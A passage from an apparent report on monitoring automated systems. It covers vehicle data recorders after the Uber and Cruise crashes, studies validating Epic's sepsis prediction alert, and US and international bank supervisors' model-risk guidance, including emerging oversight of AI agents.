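NHTSA amended the Standing General Order, effective June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash in which an automated system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The extra time may produce better reports, but it would not have fixed Cruise's, because the company knew about the dragging before it filed its first report. The Order still relies on the company's own description, and NHTSA has to request the underlying data if it wants it.

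UN Regulation 157 deals with what the car itself records. In force since January 2021, it covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a driver stays ready to take over, so it would not have applied to either crash even outside the United States. Such a car needs a data storage system for automated driving, which logs a fixed list of events. They include:

- switching the system on or off, and the driver overriding it
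- requests for the driver to take over
- emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions
- severe failures
- minimum-risk manoeuvres, in which the car brings itself to a stop because, for example, the driver has not responded
- lane changes, in systems that can make them.

Each entry has a date, a time to the second and, where relevant, a reason. Access to the data depends on national law.

*IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, a presentation by a chair of the UN working group on these recorders, described data that investigators could use "to establish the cause of any crash" (Doherty, 2021). The group later said its main aims were to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Other uses, such as deciding liability, were secondary. A list of events suits these narrower aims better, because it shows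 who or what was driving but rarely why the car acted as it did.

The UN is drafting two versions of a wider regulation on automated driving systems. One is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and the other can also serve countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, Chen and Hynd (2025) advised the British government on the data that cars should store under the regulation for monitoring safety and investigating incidents. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group's guidance on data storage has since moved into annexes of the two drafts, with two points to settle before meetings in June 2026. Even if governments adopted the text that month, they would have six months to object, so it cannot bind carmakers in 2026. Regulation 157 took just as long to come into force, from June 2020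 to January 2021.

Authorities may also share more of the information they receive in future. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed an amendment to Regulation 157 (listed by GlobalAutoRegs) that would give an approval authority 14 days to upload certain information to a common database.

### A narrow recorder or the full data

Many ordinary cars already have an event data recorder. It keeps recent readings, such as speed and braking, in temporary memory and constantly overwrites them until a crash triggers it to save them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group has chosen ten readings a second rather than two for the next version, despite industry complaints about the burden. At the Uber car's speed, this means a reading every 2 metres instead of every 10. The group is also discussing whether to record near misses, which a recorder triggered only by crashes does not save.

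The table compares what such a recorder, the event list in Regulation 157 and the full data could reveal about the two crashes.

| Question | Event data recorder | Regulation 157 events | Full sensor and software data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe: how fast was the car going? | Yes, if the impact triggered it | No | Yes |
| Tempe: was the automated system driving? | Not necessarily | Yes, until the last second | Yes |
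| Tempe: why did the car not brake in time? | No | No | Yes, with Uber's account of the design |
| San Francisco: did the car move after its first stop? | Only if it recorded for long enough | Probably, as a minimum-risk manoeuvre | Yes |
| San Francisco: was the woman underneath? | No | No | Yes, from the video |

A narrow record can also mislead. The safety driver in Tempe turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched off the automated system. If times were recorded only to the second, the override and the collision could have the same timestamp, and a company could claim that a human had been driving. The Standing General Order's 30-second window stops companies from avoiding a report this way. Volvo's airbag module had a different fault, recording a possible departure from the road 1.7 seconds after impact, apparently because further contact with the woman shook the car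 as rough ground would.

In San Francisco, officials reading an entry for a minimum-risk manoeuvre would have learned that the car had tried to reach a safe position, but not that someone was underneath it. Cruise employees recalled that the presenter used a similar term at the DMV meeting, but the officials still did not learn of the dragging.

A narrow recorder makes investigators less dependent on the company. EU rules on event data recorders, published on EUR-Lex, require protection against manipulation and access through a standard interface. Investigators can learn far more from the full data, but it includes video of everyone the car passes, and they may need the company's software and staff to interpret it. They can use both sources, as the NTSB did when it compared Volvo's figures with Uber's. A narrow recorder does not hold video or software decisions, so a regulator could require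 the company to send a hash of the complete files soon after a crash. The regulator could then detect any later cut or alteration, but would still have to obtain the files and watch the video to the end.

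## A hospital sepsis alert and the monitoring of its accuracy

Hospital staff are unlikely to notice when an alert fails to appear. If software gives a patient a low risk score and she later falls seriously ill, nobody has a reason to connect the two. Finding out how often this happens requires comparing thousands of scores with what happened to the patients. US hospitals had used one sepsis alert for about three years before researchers published what they described as its first independent validation.

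Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot be sure of the diagnosis until later. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model in 2018 to warn them sooner. Every 15 minutes, the model computed a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, and a score at or above the hospital's threshold triggered an alert. Epic had built the model from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. By 2021, Epic had 170 customers for the model, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

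### The Michigan validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with patient records at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met either the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or a definition that combined diagnosis codes with signs of inflammation and organ failure, and 2,552 stays did. Michigan Medicine's alert threshold was a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

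The table converts the results to 1,000 admissions. Because of rounding, the rows and columns do not all add up exactly.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 (missed cases) | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 (false alerts) | 774 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The alert's sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis who set it off, was 33 per cent. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was 12 per cent, so staff had to assess about eight patients with an alert to find one with sepsis.

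Many of the correct alerts also gave clinicians no new information. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis, about five per 1,000 admissions, had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one of these.

Both measures depend on the threshold, whereas the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, while Wong and colleagues measured 0.63.

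Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning that should come before use. It said Michigan's low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, while ward staff would need a higher one. A higher threshold would have produced fewer than 159 false alerts but more than 44 missed cases. It could not have improved the AUROC, so Epic's reply does not explain why the model ranked patients so poorly.

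Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, offered another explanation. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In his view, Epic had therefore built a model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides had defined onset differently.

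In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much this timing matters by using 77,582 Michigan hospital stays and changing only which of the model's scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
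| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. A hospital that counted every score would have reported an AUROC of 0.87 for a model that was no better than chance before any of these orders, when clinicians most needed it. Part of the drop may instead be due to the record containing less information about a patient early in her stay.

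Results elsewhere varied. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, an evaluation from June 2026, reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for earlier validations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

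### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis alert in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using a single weighted formula, and a hospital can train it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations were still running the first version.

Those figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUROC of the new version ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and the new version did better at every site. At thresholds chosen to give a sensitivity of 60 per cent, 13 to 26 per cent of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7 to 14 per cent of the old version's. The threshold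 needed to reach that sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so one hospital cannot safely copy another's setting.

At Michigan, the new version caught about 25 of 41 sepsis cases per 1,000 encounters, with about 160 false alerts. In 2018–19 the old version caught 22 of 66 with about as many false alerts, though the two studies defined sepsis differently and included different patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the newer study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the sensitivity falls from 60 to 42 per cent.

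Frequent false alerts can cause alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alerts. This is the opposite of automation bias, but it can also leave a patient untreated. The four health systems would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would occur within the next 12 hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, which greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

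A model can also perform well overall but poorly for some patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. The overall AUROC was 0.89. But 68 per cent of the patients had gone home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis, so they were easy to tell apart from the seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75.

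Both research teams also compared the alert's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that it mostly varied with how common sepsis was in each group. Such checks need many patients. The smallest racial category at Mass General Brigham had 36 sepsis cases in five and a half months, or fewer than seven a month, which is too few for a useful monthly comparison.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 20 per cent each, about 20 will develop the condition. A model that predicts twice the actual risk for every patient would rank them correctly but be badly calibrated. A score of 60 from Epic's new version does not mean a 60 per cent risk, and Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which more than half of the alerts were correct. They measured an average gap between predicted and observed risk of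 about five percentage points, which is large when only 2.9 per cent of patients have sepsis.

### Measuring accuracy over time

Many routine checks would have missed the first version's failure. A check of uptime, the share of time a service is running, would have found no problem as long as scores arrived every 15 minutes. A check of the inputs, which bank supervisors also ask for, could have confirmed that blood pressures and test results were complete and similar to those in Epic's original data. Neither check compares scores with diagnoses, so the model could have passed both while missing two-thirds of sepsis cases.

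*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends tracking accuracy with control charts, which factories have long used to detect faults in production. A control chart plots a measure over time and marks the limits of normal variation. Suppose a hospital expects 12 per cent of alerts to be correct and checks 200 alerts a month. Chance alone would give the monthly percentage a standard deviation of √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or about 2.3 percentage points. With limits at three standard deviations, a common choice, the hospital would investigate any month in which fewer than 5 per cent or more than 19 per cent of the alerts were correct.

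This chart would probably overlook a lasting fall to 9 per cent. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects smaller changes because it adds up the shortfalls:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (12 − xₜ) − 1.5)

Here xₜ is the percentage of correct alerts in month t, and 1.5 is an allowance for chance variation. If xₜ stays at 9 per cent, the sum grows by 1.5 each month and reaches an alarm limit of 6 after four months. A lower limit would trigger the alarm sooner, but chance variation would also set it off more often.

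Control charts detect change, so they depend on a sound baseline. If Michigan had used its own first months as the baseline, a steady 12 per cent would never have triggered an alarm. If it had used Epic's reported AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, the first large batch of results would have fallen far below it. A hospital therefore needs to validate the alert locally before it can monitor it usefully.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the first version's alerts at hospitals in four health systems as the COVID-19 pandemic began. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from about 9 per cent before the first COVID-19 case to 21 per cent three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left fewer and sicker patients, but this cannot fully explain the rise, because removing healthier patients could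 increase the percentage but not the total number of alerts. That total rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent.

Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. A chart of the daily share of patients with alerts might have prompted a review earlier. Across the 24 hospitals, that share had passed 15 per cent in the third week, well above anything in the previous two months. But the chart would not have shown whether the alerts were wrong. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the additional alerts may have identified patients who were deteriorating. Even for those patients, the hospitals' response was designed for bacterial sepsis and might not have suited a viral infection.

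### Late and disputed outcomes

Hospitals can't check a model's accuracy until they know what happened to the patients. A patient may meet the criteria for sepsis within hours of arrival, but some definitions require several days of antibiotics, and billing codes come later still. The Michigan validation appeared in June 2021, 20 months after its last patient was admitted. A model that predicts cancer or death within a year can't be fully checked until that year has passed.

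Feng and colleagues suggest using a surrogate outcome, which is available sooner than the real one and usually correlates with it. For example, a hospital could track high lactate levels while it waits for confirmed sepsis cases. It would get an earlier warning but might monitor the wrong thing, because lactate can rise for other reasons and some patients with sepsis have normal levels.

Sepsis also has no single definition. Dutta and colleagues scored the same model on the same patients using three definitions: Sepsis-3, which researchers often use; SEP-1, which is the basis for quality reports to Medicare, the federal health insurer; and the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event.

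| Definition | Cases among 198,494 encounters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A hospital could truthfully report any of these figures. SEP-1 gave the best AUROC, but alerts were more often correct under Sepsis-3, partly because it counts more patients as cases. Fixing the definition before looking at the results prevents a vendor or hospital from choosing the one that makes the alert look best. Reporting results under several definitions, as Dutta and colleagues did, shows how much the figures depend on the definition, but it gives managers three figures and no obvious one to base an alarm on.

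Using several definitions of sepsis does not help if they all miss the same patients. The Sepsis-3 criteria in the four-system study counted an infection only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated was therefore counted as not having it, and a model that also missed her was scored as correct. Physicians can look for such patients by reading records, which researchers treat as the best available standard. But if 3 per cent of patients have sepsis, physicians must read about 1,000 randomly chosen records to find 30 cases.

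### When an alert changes the outcome

A successful alert can also make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate under ordinary care, and misses another 20 who deteriorate. Its actual positive predictive value is 40 per cent, and its sensitivity is 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent. If clinicians respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of the 40 cases, the records show 20 correct alerts out of 100 and 20 detected cases out of 40. The positive predictive value then appears to be 20 per cent and the sensitivity 50 per cent. The hospital might switch off a useful model because of these lower figures.

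Treatment can also inflate the figures. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. Those orders can make her count as a Sepsis-3 case, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small.

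*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes a worse possibility, that a model can harm patients while the hospital sees a high AUROC. If a model predicts that a patient will do badly and doctors therefore withhold treatment, her death makes the prediction correct. The article also suggests that a low AUROC, such as the one from Michigan, could mean that a model is preventing the outcomes it predicts.

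That explanation seems unlikely to account for most of the Michigan result. In the later comparison, the old version ran silently, so its scores could not have prompted treatment, yet its AUROC was only 0.65 at one health system. The new version's alerts may have prevented some cases that the old one would also have flagged, but the new version performed better at every site.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) discusses several remedies. A hospital could withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy in that group. This gives a reliable estimate but may deprive patients of a useful warning, a more serious problem once staff depend on the alert. Running a model before launch without showing staff its alerts avoids this problem but does not measure its accuracy in later years.

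Hospitals can also track deaths or other patient outcomes instead of the model's accuracy. If outcomes do not improve, the model may be poor, or staff may distrust it or have no effective treatment. An improvement can be equally hard to interpret. One hospital study reported 44 per cent lower odds of death from sepsis after an alert based on Epic's model was introduced. Dutta and colleagues caution that the study identified patients from billing codes and that greater awareness of sepsis may have added milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alert prevented no deaths.

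Ansari and colleagues propose a correction based on how many cases the alert prevented:

true positive predictive value = P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

P(D | A) is the observed share of alerted patients who deteriorate, P(A) is the share of all patients who had an alert, and CE is the alert's effect on the overall rate of deterioration. In the example above, the alert prevented 20 cases among 1,000 patients, so CE is −0.02 and the true value is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40.

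CE is hard to estimate. The hospital must know how well the treatment works and account for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, and it cannot test whether it has succeeded. The correction worked in simulations, where Ansari and colleagues knew the right answer. The correction also assumes a single prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it does not yet fit a model like Epic's, which issues a new score every 15 minutes.

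### What the FDA has asked of manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, but a law that Congress passed in 2016 exempts some decision-support tools. To qualify, a tool must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
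- It supports recommendations to health professionals, so software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that matches a diagnosis to a published guideline and displays the relevant passage would usually be exempt from regulation as a medical device. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA gave software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a device. It relaxed parts of that guidance in January 2026, including its treatment of software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Epic said in 2021 that administrators could see its model's full formula, but a nurse at the bedside may still be unable to check the reasons for an alert.

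In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for tools that are medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It suggests that manufacturers include a performance monitoring plan when they apply for marketing authorisation. The plan would explain how the manufacturer will detect a change in performance, investigate the cause, correct the software and inform users. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, including which measures and data sources to choose and what should trigger a response.

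Industry groups replied that manufacturers' existing quality systems suffice. These systems require a manufacturer to investigate complaints and correct the causes of faults, which works when a monitor breaks or a program crashes. The argument is less convincing for missed sepsis cases, because staff who never received an alert have little reason to complain. The manufacturer could look for missed cases itself, but hospitals hold the patient records it would need.

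Neither FDA document obliges manufacturers to measure accuracy after authorisation. The guidance contains recommendations, and in the request for comment the FDA only asked questions. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians from August 2026, notes that most AI tools in clinical use are never systematically re-evaluated and describes surveillance after approval as "rarely funded and even more rarely mandated".

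Models that change after approval add another difficulty. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* points out that device rules traditionally assume a fixed product. Each hospital can train Epic's second version on its own patients, so the model can differ between hospitals. A manufacturer's average across all customers could therefore look normal while the alert fails at one of them.

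## How US bank supervisors ask for model monitoring

Since at least 2011, US bank supervisors have asked banks to keep checking their models. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, estimate losses and spot suspicious payments, so a model that stops working can cost them money before anyone notices.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), two of the agencies that supervise US banks, issued guidance on model monitoring in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a new text, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2, and the OCC as *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13.

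The agencies now define a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A credit score that predicts defaults fits this definition, but a fixed rule such as "refuse anyone under 18" does not.

### What a bank should check

The agencies kept the three parts of model validation that ModelOp, a software vendor, lists in its summary of SR 11-7: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

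A validator assesses conceptual soundness by asking whether the model's design makes sense. With a simple scorecard, she can ask why each input is worth the points assigned to it. With a neural network, she has no theory to question, and in the 2026 text the agencies accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models. An interpretability measure, such as a feature attribution, might show that applicants' scores fall as their income rises, which would need an explanation. Benchmarking compares the model with another one, but it is a weak substitute for understanding the design, because even if the two agree, the validator still doesn't know why either model refuses an applicant.

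Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when the bank's products, its clients or the market change. In 2011 the agencies included process verification in monitoring, which means checking that data and software work as designed. Such a check might have caught the converter that lost page two of Ana's CV. The agencies no longer list process verification in their section on monitoring, though a bank can hardly trust its other figures without it.

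The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning that objective experts criticise a model and can get it changed. The Federal Reserve wrote in 2011 that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator has the wrong incentives if her bonus depends on the number of loans, and no influence if managers can ignore her. The 2026 wording asks for much the same qualities, which it calls expertise, independence and standing. But the agencies add that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its staff. This helps a bank that cannot afford a separate validation department. It also makes an examiner's work harder, because she has to read the reviews to judge their rigour and cannot rely on a chart of who reports to whom.

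| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Review the design and the evidence from development | The same, but interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical than evaluating the theory |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare outputs with outcomes, including by back-testing | The same, in a form that suits the model and the data |
| Ongoing monitoring | Includes process verification and benchmarking | Check performance as products, clients and markets change |
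| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, independence, standing |
| Vendor models | Included | Included, even if the bank cannot see the code or data |
| Banks addressed | More effort where models matter more | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Non-compliance | Examiners often treated the text as law | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

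The new text gives banks considerable freedom. They generally validate a model before first using it, but if the business need is urgent, they can use it before validation with limits on its use or closer monitoring. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model and watch for signs that it has become material.

### Checking the inputs

A bank usually has to wait months or years to learn who repays a loan, but it can compare this month's applicants with earlier ones straight away. Suppose a bank sorts applicants into three bands by credit score. Among the people whose records it used to build the model, 20 per cent had low scores, 50 per cent middling scores and 30 per cent high scores. Last month the shares were 30, 50 and 20 per cent. The population stability index (PSI) condenses this change into one number:

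PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Here e is the expected share of applicants in a band, a is the actual share, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means the sum over all bands.

| Band | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.0405 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.405 | 0.0405 |
| Total | | | | | 0.081 |

No product can be negative, because a − e and the logarithm always have the same sign. Changes in different bands therefore cannot cancel out.

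The agencies do not prescribe this index or any limit for it. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, lenders customarily treat a value below 0.10 as stable, investigate between 0.10 and 0.20, and revalidate or replace the model above 0.20. The bank would do nothing under these thresholds, even though the share of applicants with low scores has risen by half.

The index also does not show whether applicants have become riskier or safer. It would still be 0.081 if the shares had moved the other way, from 30, 50 and 20 per cent to 20, 50 and 30. It also depends on how the bank sets the bands. If the bank merged the low and middle bands, the same applicants would produce an index of only 0.054.

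The customary limits also do not depend on the number of applicants. When nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average index of roughly (k − 1)/n, where k is the number of bands and n the number of recent applicants, as long as the original sample was much larger. With ten bands and 100 applicants a month, this is 0.09, almost enough for a warning, so a small lender that uses these limits will investigate noise. With 10,000 applicants it is 0.0009, so a large lender may overlook a value of 0.08 even though it would be strong evidence of a real change.

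### Back-testing

A model can stop working even when its PSI is zero. Suppose the bank lends to 1,000 people whose scores match the expected shares exactly. The model predicts that 10 per cent of the low band, 4 per cent of the middle band and 1 per cent of the high band will default within a year. The bank then back-tests the model by comparing these predictions with what happened.

| Band | Borrowers | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
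|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 20 | 9 |
| Middle | 500 | 20 | 21 |
| High | 300 | 3 | 13 |
| Total | 1,000 | 43 | 43 |

The PSI is zero and the total number of defaults is exactly as predicted. But a little over 4 per cent of borrowers now default in every band, so the score no longer separates safe borrowers from risky ones. This could happen if a well-paying employer closed and many borrowers with high scores lost their jobs, while conditions improved for people with low scores. The bank can detect this change in the relation between score and default only by looking at the outcomes in each band.

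Chance is unlikely to explain the extra defaults in the high band. If 300 borrowers each have a 1 per cent risk of default, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is √(300 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 1.7. Ten more defaults than predicted is nearly six standard deviations. This assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, so a bank should allow for larger swings before it blames the model.

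Loan outcomes, like those for sepsis alerts, arrive late, which limits back-testing. However, missed payments in the first three months can serve as a surrogate outcome.

### Comparison with a challenger model

A challenger is a second model that scores the same applicants while the bank continues to decide with the first. The bank can see immediately where the two disagree. For example, out of 1,000 applicants, the current model might approve 30 whom the challenger would refuse and refuse 30 whom the challenger would approve.

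The bank lends to the first 30, and six of them default. A 4 per cent risk would have meant about one default, so the challenger seems to have detected risk that the current model missed. The bank cannot make the same comparison for the other 30 because it never lent to them. It could approve a few of them at random to find out, but it would have to accept some losses and explain to its managers why it lent to people its own model rejected.

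Agreement between the two models is less informative, particularly if the bank built both from the same data. If that data doesn't cover a recession, both models may underestimate defaults in the next one. The agencies warn about this when they discuss aggregate risk, asking banks to consider models that share data, assumptions or methods. A challenger from another supplier or with a different design is a more independent check, though the bank may find it harder to learn why the two models disagree.

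### Models that a bank buys

A bank that buys a credit model may not receive its code, its data or a full description of its method. The agencies still expect the bank to understand the design and the development data, and to monitor the model's performance. The bank can do much of the monitoring without the code, as Michigan's researchers did when they compared Epic's sepsis scores with their own patients' records.

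Finding the cause of a problem is harder. If the supplier updates the model without telling the bank, the share of applicants in each score band may change even though the applicants are the same as before. The PSI then rises, and the bank may look for a change in its customers that never happened. Logging the model version with each score would prevent this mistake, as long as the supplier gives every update a new version number. Rescoring a fixed set of old applications each month would also reveal an unannounced change.

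Banks may also soon get more freedom in managing third-party risk. In September 2026 the agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on suppliers and other third parties because they believed banks and examiners had often applied it too broadly. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the draft would let a bank accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or alternatives are few. A bank would also not face supervisory action merely for departing from the new guidance.

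### Generative and agentic AI

The agencies' guidance excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions with little supervision, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applicants but not a chatbot that answers customers. For the excluded systems, the agencies tell banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls.

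In April the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have done so, since the OCC's (2026) list of bulletins contained no such request by 13 November 2026, so its exact questions are not public. When five agencies made a similar request in March 2021, they asked how financial institutions managed the risks of AI and what obstacles they faced in adopting it, according to Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The FDIC has also issued its own request about examinations of banks' information technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC mentions agentic AI in the request and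 asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from a controlled experiment.

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests that examiners judge a system mainly by the possible consequences of a failure and by how much the system can do without a person. A simple rule-based agent that can make payments could therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The rule-based agent might not count as a model under the April guidance, which excludes fixed rules.

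The OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its supplier keeps changing it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework covers real-time observability as well as monitoring, so that a bank looks for rare, harmful events as well as average performance. Averages can hide such events, as the monthly refusal rate hid the mistake in Ana's case. Neither law firm reads the framework as imposing new requirements on banks.

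By June 2026, US bank examiners wanted banks to map their use of AI in lending and sanctions checks, and asked whether banks had "kill switches", according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, they were also asking whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

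Smaller banks may get similar questions from the states. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners. According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, a bank that says it uses no AI might still have to show a list of its software and suppliers and a record of recent updates, because a supplier may have added AI in a routine update.

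### Supervisors outside the United States

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published its own principles, SS1/23, in 2023 and applied them from May 2024. They cover banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using internal models. The Authority expects each bank to name a senior manager responsible for model risk. Unlike the US definition of a model, which requires quantitative estimates, the Authority's definition includes outputs that are not numbers, so it can cover a system that produces text.

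In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all the financial institutions it supervises. The guidelines explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents, and the Authority would expect institutions to keep an inventory of their AI and monitor it after deployment. The US agencies, by contrast, said they were waiting to write general expectations for these systems because the systems are still changing.

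*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, examines explainability more closely. It warns that post-hoc explanations can be inaccurate or unstable. It would still let banks use complex models that are hard to explain if the models perform better and the banks add safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, it suggests restricting their use or setting a minimum for the capital requirement they produce. SR 26-2 gives banks similar room to use models that are hard to explain, but without such limits.

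International guidance may follow. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, consulted on sound practices for AI in the summer of 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, said in *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the FSB planned to finish the report later that year. She asked respondents where the draft might be too rigid, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*.

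### Flexible principles or binding rules

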